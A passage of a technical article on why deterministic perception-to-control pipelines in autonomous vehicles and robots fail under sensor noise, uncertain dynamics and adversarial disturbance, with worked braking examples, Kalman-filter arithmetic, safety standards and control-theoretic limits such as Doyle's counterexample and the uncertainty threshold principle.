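# Limits of deterministic perception and control pipelines for safety-critical robots under severe sensor noise and adversarial disturbance

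## How a deterministic pipeline turns readings into actions

Most robots, self-driving cars and automated aircraft run their software as a chain of stages. Sensors take readings, perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, an estimator combines that description with earlier ones, a planner picks a manoeuvre, and a controller converts the manoeuvre into commands for brakes, motors or rudders. In a deterministic pipeline, each stage passes on a single output with no measure of its uncertainty, and the same inputs always give the same action.

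That one answer is a point estimate, a single best value such as a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead. A fuller answer would be a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given all readings so far. Control engineers call it certainty equivalence when a controller treats the point estimate as the true state. In some idealised problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this works as well as using the full belief. In others, it can lead a vehicle into a collision that the same sensors gave enough information to avoid. Much of the difficulty of the subject is distinguishing these collisions from ones that no controller with those sensors could have prevented.

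Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) write in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive, even when some of their modules produce highly uncertain outputs.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

AUTOSAR, a consortium that writes software standards for the car industry, publishes a demonstration brake assistant with a very simple version of the stages. According to *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019), a camera sends a frame about every 50 milliseconds. One component marks the travel lane in the frame, the next detects vehicles in that lane and estimates their distance, and the last uses the list of vehicles to decide whether to make an emergency stop. Larger systems add a tracker, which follows each object over time,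 and a predictor, which works out where the object will go.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and follow one frame through such a system.

The detector draws a box around the vehicle and attaches a confidence score. The pipeline passes on boxes that score above a threshold as vehicles and discards the rest. This is the first step that loses information, because later software treats a doubtful detection the same as a clear one and has no record of a vehicle that scored just below the threshold. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows that in simulated rain and fog, a standard detector gave nearby vehicles lower scores and missed one altogether.

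The tracker then matches the box with earlier ones and works out the object's distance and speed. Many trackers also compute their own uncertainty. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that these trackers are recursive Bayesian filters, programs that update a belief with every new reading. They also note that the usual interface passes only the most likely state to the next stage, which leaves out the variance the tracker has already computed.

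Next, a deterministic planner treats the predicted paths of other road users as known (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*). It compares two distances to determine whether the vehicle should stop. The controller then applies the brake pressure that should produce the planned deceleration, assuming the tyres will deliver it.

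A system that uses a single neural network, trained to turn camera images into a trajectory, can still rely on deterministic intermediate estimates. According to *UncAD* (2025), which proposes adding map uncertainty to such systems, they typically build a deterministic map of the road before planning.

Miao and colleagues write the loop in one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x is the true state, e the environment (light, fog, rain), h the perception software, g the controller and f the physics of the vehicle. The controller receives h(x, e), never x. Miao and colleagues combined three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather into 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the controller received true distances from the simulator, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure when it received distances from the camera software. The researchers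 chose five of the six weathers for being extreme, and the nine safe runs were exactly the clear-weather ones, so 45 in 54 doesn't estimate how often such a car would fail on ordinary roads. Because the controllers and roads stayed the same, the failures can be attributed to perception. The comparison cannot show how many of them came from discarded uncertainty, because fog also removes information that no later stage could recover.

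### The Kalman filter in outline

The classic recursive Bayesian filter is the Kalman filter, and it alternates two steps. First it predicts: from the last estimate and a model of the motion, it computes what the gap should be now, and it widens the uncertainty a little because the model is imperfect. Then it corrects: it takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new reading, with more weight on whichever has the smaller variance. For a single quantity, with P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the reading, the correction is

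K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

Suppose the predicted gap is 33 m and the new reading is 27 m, each with a variance of 50 m² (a standard deviation of about 7 m). Then K is one half, the new estimate is 30 m, and the new variance is 25 m² (a standard deviation of 5 m). The filter outputs both the estimate and its standard deviation, but a deterministic pipeline passes on only the estimate.

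The formula for the new variance does not use the reading. If the prediction had been 60 m and the reading 0 m, the basic filter would still have produced 30 m with a standard deviation of 5 m, so engineers often add a test that rejects readings too far from the prediction. The 5 m follows entirely from the noise model that an engineer supplied, and it is correct only if the errors average to zero, have the stated variance and are unrelated from one reading to the next. The filter also assumes linear motion, but vehicles turn, so practical trackers use variants such as the extended Kalman filter, which approximates the curved motion with a straight line at each step. Xu and colleagues run several of these in parallel, one for each action another driver might take at a junction.

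### A gap of 30 metres

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 m to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. Based on the point estimate of 30 m, the car can stop with 1.4 m to spare.

Now bring back the standard deviation of 5 m, and take the belief to be a normal distribution centred on 30 m. The chance that the true gap is shorter than the stopping distance is

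1 − Φ(1.43 / 5) = 1 − Φ(0.286) ≈ 0.39

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is a 39% chance that the car cannot stop in time. Xu and colleagues compute the probability of a collision between two vehicles with the same formula. Their margin is the distance by which the vehicles should miss each other, and their standard deviation combines the uncertainty about both positions.

The point estimate is the same in every row of the table below, and so is the deterministic pipeline's action.

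| Standard deviation of the gap estimate | Chance that an estimated 30 m is too short | Estimated gap at which that chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.2% | 29.7 m |
| 1 m | 8% | 30.9 m |
| 5 m | 39% | 40.2 m |
| 10 m | 44% | 51.8 m |

Certainty equivalence accounts for only part of the 39%. Once the estimate has fallen to 30 m, full braking is the best action for any of these standard deviations, and if the car has no room to swerve, no controller with the same sensors could do better. The avoidable error came earlier, in the rule for when to start braking. If a planner waits until the estimated gap equals the stopping distance, it has only a one-half chance of stopping in time. A planner that also receives the 5 m standard deviation and is set to allow a 1% risk starts braking at 40.2 m. The drawback is that it brakes almost 12 m earlier on every such approach, including the many where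 braking later would have been enough.

Uncertainty does not always affect what the car should do. With 100 m of clear road ahead, an error of 5 m makes no difference, and with only 15 m, the car should brake either way. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) defines a measure of how much uncertainty matters, called the expected planning gain. The software generates plausible versions of the scene, plans for each one, and estimates how much the plan would improve, on average, if the uncertainty were resolved. Discarding the variance does harm when the expected gain is large.

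### Noise, uncertain dynamics and interference

Sensor noise is any difference between a reading and the true quantity, and its kinds behave very differently in a filter.

- Independent scatter: each reading misses by a random amount that has nothing to do with the last miss. Averaging works well here. Twenty-five readings with a standard deviation of 5 m give a mean with a standard deviation of 1 m.
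- Time-correlated error: a miss tends to persist, as when a reflection stays on the lens for a second. If every pair of those 25 readings has a correlation of 0.5, the mean keeps a standard deviation of 3.6 m.
- Bias: the same offset every time, for instance from a camera that sits at a slightly wrong angle. Averaging does nothing against it.
- Heavy tails: very large errors turn up far more often than a normal distribution allows. Under a normal distribution, a miss of five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million readings, or once a day at 20 readings per second. A radar that sometimes locks on to a bridge instead of a car could produce one every few minutes.
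- Dropouts: no reading arrives. At 20 m/s the car covers a metre per 50-millisecond frame, so two lost frames use up more than the 1.4 m margin.
- Scene-dependent error: the size or direction of the miss changes with weather, light or whatever happens to be in view. This is why Miao and colleagues write perception as a function of the environment as well as of the state.

Dynamic uncertainty is uncertainty about how the robot, or the things around it, will move. On a wet road the brakes might deliver 6 m/s² instead of 7. The stopping distance then grows to 33.3 m, and this change can't be detected by measuring the gap, however accurately.

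An adversarial disturbance is one that somebody chooses in order to cause failure. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats sensor errors, adversarial interference and environmental disturbances alike as shifts of the system's input. This is convenient, but it hides a difference that matters for safety arguments. A random 2 m error lengthens the estimated gap about as often as it shortens it, whereas an attacker lengthens it just when braking has to begin. Frequencies from past driving cannot give the probability of such an attack.

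"Severe" noise can therefore be large, like the 5 m above, or small but of a kind that the noise model leaves out. Suppose a sensor has only 0.2 m of scatter but an undetected bias of 2 m towards long readings. At an estimate of 30 m, the filter calculates a chance of less than one in a trillion that the gap is too short to stop in. The true gap is around 28 m, and the real chance is 99.8%. Passing on the standard deviation would not have helped here, because the standard deviation was itself wrong.

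### Four properties under one word

Engineers call a system "deterministic" for at least four different reasons.

1. Its stages pass on point estimates.
2. It gives the same output for the same input. Menard and colleagues define a deterministic program as one that has exactly one behaviour for a given starting state and inputs.
3. It meets fixed deadlines.
4. It does not randomise its actions, so it never picks a manoeuvre by drawing lots.

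The limits discussed here come mainly from the first property, because that is where the pipeline loses the uncertainty. A fully deterministic pipeline also has the second property, but real systems often have only one of the two.

AUTOSAR's brake assistant passes on plain distance estimates, but its behavior is not repeatable. Each component wakes every 50 milliseconds on its own schedule and reads whatever is in a one-item buffer. Sometimes a new frame overwrites an old one before any component has read it, and sometimes the software pairs the lane from one frame with the image from another. Over 20 runs, Menard and colleagues found such errors at rates between 0.018% and 22.25%, with a mean of 5.60%. The rate seemed to depend mostly on when the components happened to start.

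A pipeline can also be repeatable and still report its uncertainty. Deglurkar and colleagues model each stage as a function that returns an answer and an uncertainty measure, which is "null" if the stage computes none. They assume that every stage is deterministic in the second sense, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A Kalman filter fits this description because the same readings always give the same mean and variance.

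A system can meet its deadlines without being deterministic. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a synthetic copy of a self-driving system with 24 components, running on ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System), which is widely used software for passing messages between the parts of a robot. After the first five seconds of each run, every signal took at most 101.8 milliseconds to travel from the laser scanner to the vehicle's controls, so the system would have met a 102-millisecond deadline. Yet the order in which the planner received its inputs changed between runs. For 12 of 15 pairs of inputs, the share of cycles in which one came first shifted by more than ten percentage points, and for three pairs the usual order reversed completely.

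As for the fourth property, a planner can test thousands of randomly drawn trajectories and still be repeatable if it starts its random number generator from the same seed on every run. A planner that works from a full belief may always choose the single best action.

### The case for deterministic design

Faults that appear once and cannot be reproduced are among the worst problems for test engineers. In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) give a ROS 2 example in which a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detected objects. In one run the detector takes slightly longer than usual, so the planner uses objects from the second camera image instead of the third. If the resulting command causes a crash in simulation, a repeat of the test with identical code and inputs may pass. *RSLCPP* (2026), a tool for repeatable ROS 2 simulations,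 addresses the same problem. The survey *Simulation to Reality* (2025) lists deterministic execution among the important criteria for testing automated vehicles, and notes that even inherently deterministic software can become nondeterministic when message delays vary.

If a system is repeatable, the result of a test holds for every later run on the same inputs, and an engineer can replay the log of a failure stage by stage to find the wrong value. Menard and colleagues note that the nuclear, aviation and railway industries often rely on programming languages designed to rule out unrepeatable behaviour. For car software, AUTOSAR has a comparable rule that each component reads its inputs and writes its outputs at times fixed in advance, regardless of when the computation between them runs. Huang and colleagues apply the rule to ROS 2 and prove that an application's behaviour then depends on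 neither the scheduling nor the machine.

Running the pipeline at fixed instants increases its average delay. In the experiment by Teper and colleagues, the average delay from scanner to controls under default ROS 2 ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds, depending on the run. Under deterministic execution it was 100.8 to 100.9 milliseconds in every run, which is consistent enough for engineers to plan around. A robot moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 100 milliseconds, more than the whole margin in the braking example. But the worst-case delays of the two versions were nearly equal, at about 102 milliseconds, and engineers have to allow for the worst case in a safety argument.

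These points support repeatability and predictable timing, but they don't justify discarding the variance, and people who defend deterministic pipelines on these grounds often claim more than their arguments support. The narrower case for point estimates themselves has some force, because planning with uncertainty can take a lot of computation and can fail outright. Xu and colleagues explain that a planner with a hard limit on collision probability needs more clearance as uncertainty grows, until the clearance exceeds the width of the road and no plan satisfies the limit. Planners that search over beliefs face a tree of possibilities that grows exponentially with how far ahead they look. A wrong variance can also cause dangerous behavior. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a car swerves aggressively to avoid predictions whose stated uncertainty is badly wrong.

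Engineers usually protect against errors in a point estimate with a fixed safety margin. If the standard deviation is always 5 m, braking 11.6 m before the stopping distance keeps the chance of too short a gap at 1%, and the car doesn't need to calculate probabilities while driving. This works well as long as the noise stays as it was when the engineers chose the margin, but noise can depend on the scene. If fog doubles the standard deviation to 10 m, the same margin leaves a 12% chance of too short a gap. In clear air with a standard deviation of 1 m, the car brakes more than 9 m earlier than the 1% target requires.

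### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two international standards each cover part of the safety of a road vehicle's electronics. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with malfunctions. Developers following it analyse the hazards a malfunction could cause, set safety goals for the whole vehicle, and prevent or control the random hardware failures and design faults that could violate those goals. Work on a third edition began in 2023. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL said it did not expect the new edition before 2027.

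ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if everything works as intended. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that can remain even then. ISO already lists the current first edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as due for revision. The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for a picture of their surroundings, which ISO (2022) defines as "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous". Developers must look for weaknesses in the system's specification or performance and for the conditions that trigger them. The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. Where the risk is too high, developers change the system's design or restrict its use. They then test it in known hazardous scenarios, gather evidence about unknown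 ones, and monitor the vehicles in service.

The braking example falls under ISO 21448. The camera works, the filter computes correctly, and the planner correctly finds that 30 m is more than 28.6 m. The standard calls the sensor's poor accuracy in fog a performance insufficiency and the fog the triggering condition. If an attacker had increased the estimate to 30 m, the case would fall outside ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434.

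## Mathematical limits under random noise and uncertain dynamics

In the 1960s, control theorists proved the separation theorem, which shows that certainty-equivalent control is optimal when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic and the model is correct. Few robots meet all four conditions. Other theorems establish limits on what a robot can achieve outside those conditions. Some of these limits apply only to certainty-equivalent controllers, while others apply to any controller that receives the same sensor readings.

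### The separation theorem

Let x be a car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane. A steering command u changes the offset, gusts of wind w disturb it, and the sensor's reading y contains an error v:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Engineers want to minimise the average total of q x² + r u², where q weights being off centre and r weights steering. If they know a and b, and if w and v are normally distributed with known variances and independent from one step to the next, the best possible controller has two parts. A Kalman filter computes the mean of the belief, x̂, and a controller applies u = −L x̂. The gain L is the one that would be best with a perfect sensor and no wind, so the engineers can choose it without knowing the noise variances.

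This works because the average of x² over a belief with mean x̂ and variance P is x̂² + P. In a Kalman filter, P depends on neither the readings nor the commands, because the filter receives each command and can subtract its effect. Noise therefore raises the cost by an amount that no command can change. If the estimate puts the car 0.3 m to the right of centre and a command shifts it by u metres, the average squared offset becomes (0.3 + u)² + P. This is lowest at u = −0.3, whether the belief's standard deviation is a centimetre or a metre.

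Under these conditions a deterministic pipeline loses nothing by leaving out the variance when it hands over its estimate.

When the dynamics and sensor are linear, commands cannot change the uncertainty about the state, but for many robots they can. For example, a car that creeps forward at a blind junction sees more of the road it is about to cross. Parikh (1979), in the MIT thesis *Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Linear Random Parameter Systems*, explains that such a command has a "dual effect", on the state and on the uncertainty about the state, and that the best controller may have to trade one against the other. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its state estimate as exact, so it does not choose commands to reduce uncertainty.

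The standard linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) control problem assumes Gaussian noise, but if the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the mean of the belief is enough for other kinds of noise too. The Kalman filter is no longer the right way to compute that mean when the noise is not Gaussian.

Safety-critical robots most obviously violate the condition that the cost is quadratic. A quadratic cost penalizes stopping a metre early as much as stopping a metre late, but hitting the car ahead is far worse than stopping short of it. This asymmetry is why the variance mattered in the braking example, even with a normally distributed belief and a correct model of the brakes.

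The theorem also assumes a single controller that has all the past readings. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-step problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, but gave its two controllers different information. Some nonlinear control rules achieve a lower cost in this problem than any linear rule, and nobody has found the best rule.

### An obstacle on the left or on the right

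A more extreme failure can occur with only two possible obstacle positions. Suppose a sensor can measure how far an obstacle lies from the robot's path but not on which side. The obstacle is equally likely to be 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right. The robot hits it only if their centres come within 1 m of each other, so driving straight on is safe.

The mean of −2 and +2 is 0, so a pipeline that passes the mean to the planner reports an obstacle straight ahead. The planner steers the robot 2 m to one side, as far as the road allows, and the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the obstacle.

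If the planner also receives the variance, which is 4 m², it has a normal distribution centred on the path with a standard deviation of 2 m. The table gives the chance of a collision on each path under each of the three descriptions of the obstacle.

| Path | Mean only | Normal distribution with the same mean and variance | Actual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Swerve 2 m left | 0% | 24% | 50% |
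| Swerve 2 m right | 0% | 24% | 50% |

The planner still swerves because the Kalman filter's estimated distribution has the correct spread but the wrong shape. The filter can only represent a distribution with one peak, and the correct distribution here has two. A tracker that kept two separate hypotheses would solve the problem.

Some pipelines pass on the most likely state instead of the mean. That works in this example, because the path ahead is clear whether the obstacle is 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, but it can fail in others. Suppose the obstacle is 2 m to the left with probability 40%, dead ahead with probability 30%, and half a metre to the right with probability 30%. The most likely position is on the left, so the planner drives straight on and has a 60% chance of a collision. Swerving 2 m to the right would be safe in all three cases.

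In both versions the readings contained enough information to find a collision-free path, but the pipeline discarded it by reducing the belief to one position. The linear dynamics did not cause this failure. If the task were instead to meet the obstacle by minimizing the expected squared distance to it, the mean would be the right target.

### Doyle's counterexample

The separation theorem assumes that the engineer's model is exactly right. By the 1970s engineers knew that the controller half of the LQG design could tolerate considerable model error. If the controller measures the full state perfectly, the system stays stable when the actuators have anywhere from half to twice the effect that the model predicts. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* give the conditions for this kind of guarantee, mainly positive weights on the state and on the control effort. *Guaranteed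 margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

His system has two states, and only x₁ has a sensor:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the disturbance w has intensity σ. The best controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the state estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the sensor reading and x̂₁, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

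Now let the actuator deliver m times the command, while the filter goes on assuming that it delivers exactly the command. Doyle worked out the characteristic polynomial of the whole loop, whose roots determine whether errors die out or grow. Only its last two coefficients depend on m, and the loop can be stable only if both are positive:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, then d = f = 10. The first inequality becomes 101 − 100m > 0, so m must be below 1.01. The second becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test for a fourth-degree polynomial raises the lower limit to 0.93. An actuator 2% stronger than its specification therefore makes this optimal controller unstable. With d = f = 100, the upper limit falls to 1.0001, and larger values of q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily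 small.

Doyle pointed out that the margins shrink when the designer puts less weight on control effort or assumes a larger disturbance, though engineers had often regarded both as ways to make a design more tolerant. He added that the margins can also vanish when the system is stable to begin with.

The same sensor and actuator allow a very large stability margin with a different controller. One such controller adds the sensor reading to its rate of change, multiplies the sum by −20 and smooths the result over a hundredth of a second. The loop is then stable for every m above about 0.10. However, this controller amplifies fast sensor noise up to 2,000 times, so it would do badly on Doyle's own cost function. The optimal controller is fragile because it is designed for one exact model and relies on the filter's estimate, which depends on the same model.

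One counterexample proves that there is no general guarantee, but it does not show how often real designs are this fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margin of each LQG design and may be able to improve it by adding fictitious noise to the model used to design the filter. This deliberately makes the filter's estimates less accurate under the nominal model.

### The uncertainty threshold principle

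In Doyle's example the actuator's error is constant, and a different controller can cope with it. When the dynamics vary at random from one moment to the next, there can be a point beyond which no controller copes. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, found that point for a system with one state:

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + b(t) u(t)

Here a is the factor by which the error grows without correction, and b is the effect of a correction. Both are redrawn at every step from distributions known to the controller, but it must choose u before the values are available. The controller measures x exactly.

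Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, give a short derivation. With a correction u = h x, the average of x² is multiplied at each step by

E[a²] + 2h E[ab] + h² E[b²]

where E stands for the average. The best choice is h = −E[ab] / E[b²], which leaves the factor

θ = E[a²] − E[ab]² / E[b²]

The mean-square error shrinks if θ is below 1 and grows without limit if θ is above 1. In the second case, every controller's total cost over an endless run is infinite, so the problem of minimising it has no solution. Ku and colleagues prove the stability result for linear feedback, but the argument extends to nonlinear controllers because the average of the next x² is at least θ times the present x², whatever u the controller picks and however it uses the past.

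Suppose the error doubles at every step (a = 2), and a correction has the intended effect on average (b has mean 1) with standard deviation s. A legged robot on a floor with patchy grip might behave roughly like this. In this case, θ = 4 − 4/(1 + s²). A certainty-equivalent controller with no penalty on control effort would assume b = 1 and apply u = −2x, which would remove the error in one step if that assumption held. With random b, the mean-square error is multiplied by 4s² at each step.

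| Standard deviation of b | Factor per step, certainty equivalence | Factor per step, best controller | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.60x |
| 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.93 | −1.54x |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.32 | −1.34x |

The threshold, θ = 1, lies at a standard deviation of 0.577. At 0.5, the best controller reduces the mean-square error by 20% per step. At 0.7, no controller can keep the error from growing by at least 32% per step, to more than 15 times its initial value after ten steps. The middle row is the relevant case for deterministic pipelines because, between 0.5 and 0.577, the certainty-equivalent controller makes the error grow while a more cautious one, with the same perfect measurements, makes it shrink. Parikh observes the same caution in larger systems, where the best controller acts less strongly when the effects of its commands are more uncertain.

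The state in the bottom row is already known exactly, so better sensors would not help. The threshold is therefore the clearest example of a limit that comes from uncertain dynamics alone.

However, mean-square error gives a lot of weight to rare, very large errors. If b follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.7 and the controller applies −1.34x, the error in a typical run shrinks over the long term, to about 62% of its previous size per step. The mean-square error still grows because a few runs hit a streak of bad draws and reach enormous errors. Those few runs may be the whole problem for a safety engineer, but they don't mean that every robot above the threshold soon fails.

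The assumption of independent draws is also pessimistic. A wet road tends to stay wet, so a controller can learn from its last few commands how well the brakes are working. Parikh therefore describes independent draws as a kind of worst case. He adopts them because, when the controller can learn, the problem has no exact solution except in special cases. He also found that the threshold has no tractable formula for systems with several states.

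Ku and colleagues found that a controller can be optimal for discounted future costs and still leave the system unstable. This matters for learned controllers, whose designers often discount future costs. With a discount factor of α per step, an optimal controller exists as long as θ is below 1/α. For example, if the standard deviation of b is 0.6, θ is 1.06, which is below the limit of about 1.11 for an α of 0.9. An optimal controller therefore exists, but the mean-square error under it grows by at least 6% per step.

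### Sensor errors that grow with the quantity measured

Random factors can also affect the sensor reading. In *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, Ding, Peres and colleagues (2016) studied a system in which the error grows by a known factor a at each step and corrections work exactly as intended. The sensor reports the true error multiplied by a random number Z with mean 1 and variance σ², so readings of large errors are less accurate in absolute terms than readings of small ones. They point out that sampling at slightly irregular times produces this kind of noise, because an unstable state has grown by an unpredictable factor by the time a late sample arrives.

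A controller that takes each reading at face value applies u = a y, and its mean-square error changes by a factor of a²σ² per step. The best linear controller first divides the reading by 1 + σ², and it keeps the mean-square error bounded as long as

a ≤ √(1 + 1/σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.24 for this controller and 2 for the naive one. Ding and colleagues proved that no linear controller can do better, even using all past readings. A nonlinear controller with one step of memory can do better, but in their worked case, with σ = 1, it raised the limit only from 1.4142 to about 1.4158.

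Their main theorem applies to every controller, linear or not. For a broad class of noise distributions that includes the normal distribution, the probability that the state stays within any fixed bound falls to zero once the growth factor exceeds a critical value. This is worse than the failure above the uncertainty threshold, where most runs may still go well. The proof assumes that the controller also receives a rounded value of the logarithm of the true state at each step, and shows that it loses track of the state even with this extra information. The theorem does not give the critical value, so for a particular robot there is a gap between the growth that the best-known controller can handle and the growth that is provably impossible to control.

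The data-rate theorems are older and easier to apply. If an error grows by a factor a per step, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits of noiseless information per step to stabilise it. If the error doubles, the controller needs more than one bit per step, because the range of possible states also doubles and each reading has to cut that range at least in half.

### A bound from the sensor's information

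Most robots have tasks that can't be reduced to keeping one number small. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives a limit that applies to any task with a bounded reward. One question that motivated the work was whether a self-driving car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate that no software could reduce.

Their bound combines two quantities. One is the amount of information that the sensor's reading carries about the state. In the simplest version this is the mutual information I, which is zero if the reading is unrelated to the state. The other is the reward of the best open-loop policy, R₀, which a robot could earn with its sensors switched off. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot makes a single decision, the bound is the largest number p for which

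p log(p/R₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If I = 0, p must equal R₀. The more information the sensor provides, the further p can rise above R₀.

In the two-sided obstacle example, going straight was always safe, so R₀ = 1 and the robot needed no sensor. If a wall blocks the middle and either the left or the right is also blocked, the best open-loop policy succeeds half the time. A sensor that correctly identifies the blocked side 80% of the time supplies 0.28 bits, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is exactly 0.8. The bound is tight in this case, because a robot that acts on the sensor's reading succeeds 80% of the time.

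The proof compares any policy's average reward R under real sensor readings with its average reward under scrambled readings, which are drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the state. Scrambled readings carry no information about the state, so no policy can average more than R₀ with them. The two cases differ only in how the readings depend on the state. By the data processing inequality, turning readings into actions and rewards can't make the two cases easier to tell apart than the readings themselves do. The divergence between R and the scrambled reward is therefore no larger than the average divergence between real and scrambled readings. Choosing the scrambled distribution that minimizes this average makes it equal to I, and solving for R gives the bound. The bound applies to every policy, including neural networks of any size and planners that use the full belief.

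For a task with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last step, applying the same bound at each one for every possible sequence of earlier actions. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice the method only suits short tasks with few possible actions.

### The lava problem

A standard test problem has five cells in a row. The third is the goal and the fifth is lava, and a robot that enters either stays there. The robot starts in any cell except the lava, with equal probability. Over five steps, it moves left or right and receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

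The sequence left, right, right leads to the goal from every starting cell, so a robot can do well without sensing. Majumdar and colleagues calculated an average reward of 3.425 for this open-loop policy. They then gave the robot a sensor that reports one of the five cells at random, and computed an upper bound of 3.5 on the average reward any policy could achieve with it. Random readings can't improve on the best fixed sequence, so the true maximum is 3.425 and the bound is only 0.075 too high.

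We can add two more robots to the problem. One has a perfect sensor. The other has the useless sensor but acts as if every reading were correct, moving right if the reading is one of the first two cells and left otherwise.

| Starting cell | Left, right, right, without looking | Perfect sensor | Useless sensor, taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.16 |
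| 3 (goal) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.425 | 4.1 | 2.71 |

The robot that trusts its sensor does worse than one that doesn't use a sensor at all. From cell 4, it has a 40% chance of walking into the lava on its first move. The sensor causes the drop from 4.1 to 3.425, which no software can recover. The pipeline causes the further drop to 2.71, but this pipeline is very crude and has no filter to detect when successive readings are inconsistent.

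For sensors between useless and perfect, Majumdar and colleagues compared their bounds with the exact optimum from a solver that plans over the full belief. The bounds followed the optimum fairly closely and took about 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with about 20 seconds for the exact solution. The divergence measure that gave the tightest bound varied with the sensor's accuracy. Since every version is valid, an engineer can compute several and keep the lowest.

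### Catching a ball and dodging obstacles

In a second example, a simulated robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no open-loop policy works well and the sensor matters much more than in the lava problem. Majumdar and colleagues tested a controller that combines a Kalman filter with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead from the current estimate. With a noiseless sensor, the controller achieved a higher reward than the theoretical maximum for a sensor with position errors of 0.5 m (one standard deviation) and velocity errors of 0.75 m/s in the horizontal direction. This proves that the noisy sensor is worse for this task, whatever controller is used with it.

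This controller relies on certainty equivalence, and its reward fell with increasing noise much as the bound did. Certainty equivalence may well do little harm here, since the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The comparison can't establish this, however, because any gap between a controller and the bound could come from a poor controller or a loose bound.

The most realistic example is a drone that faces six randomly placed pillars and picks one of ten manoeuvres after a single look. Its depth sensor measures distance along a fan of rays. The measurements have random errors, and each ray has some chance of missing a pillar completely, so the noise is not Gaussian. The reward is 1 for a flight without a collision, so the bound limits the probability of a safe flight. With five rays, a 5% chance of a miss and distance errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, no policy can fly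 safely more than 79% of the time, a limit estimated by sampling with 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor of the same quality flew safely about 86% of the time. A network with a sensor range of 1.5 m also did better than any policy could with a range of 0.9 m.

These limits depend on the set-up as well as on the sensor. The drone can't slow down, take a second look or choose a manoeuvre outside its set of ten, and any of these might let it exceed 79%. Majumdar and colleagues also assume the sensor's noise model is accurate, and leave inaccurate models to future work. If fog makes the real sensor worse than the model, the true limit is lower than the calculated one.

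### Limits on every policy and limits on certainty equivalence

An engineer can distinguish the two kinds of limit by asking whether another controller with the same sensor readings and actuators provably does better.

| Result | Limits every policy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided obstacle | No, only pipelines that reduce the belief to a mean or a single peak | Driving straight on is always safe |
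| Doyle's vanishing margins | No, only the optimal controller and filter for one exact model | Another controller with the same sensor tolerates a far wider range of actuator strength |
| Random dynamics, b with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.577 | No, only certainty equivalence | A smaller correction makes the mean-square error shrink |
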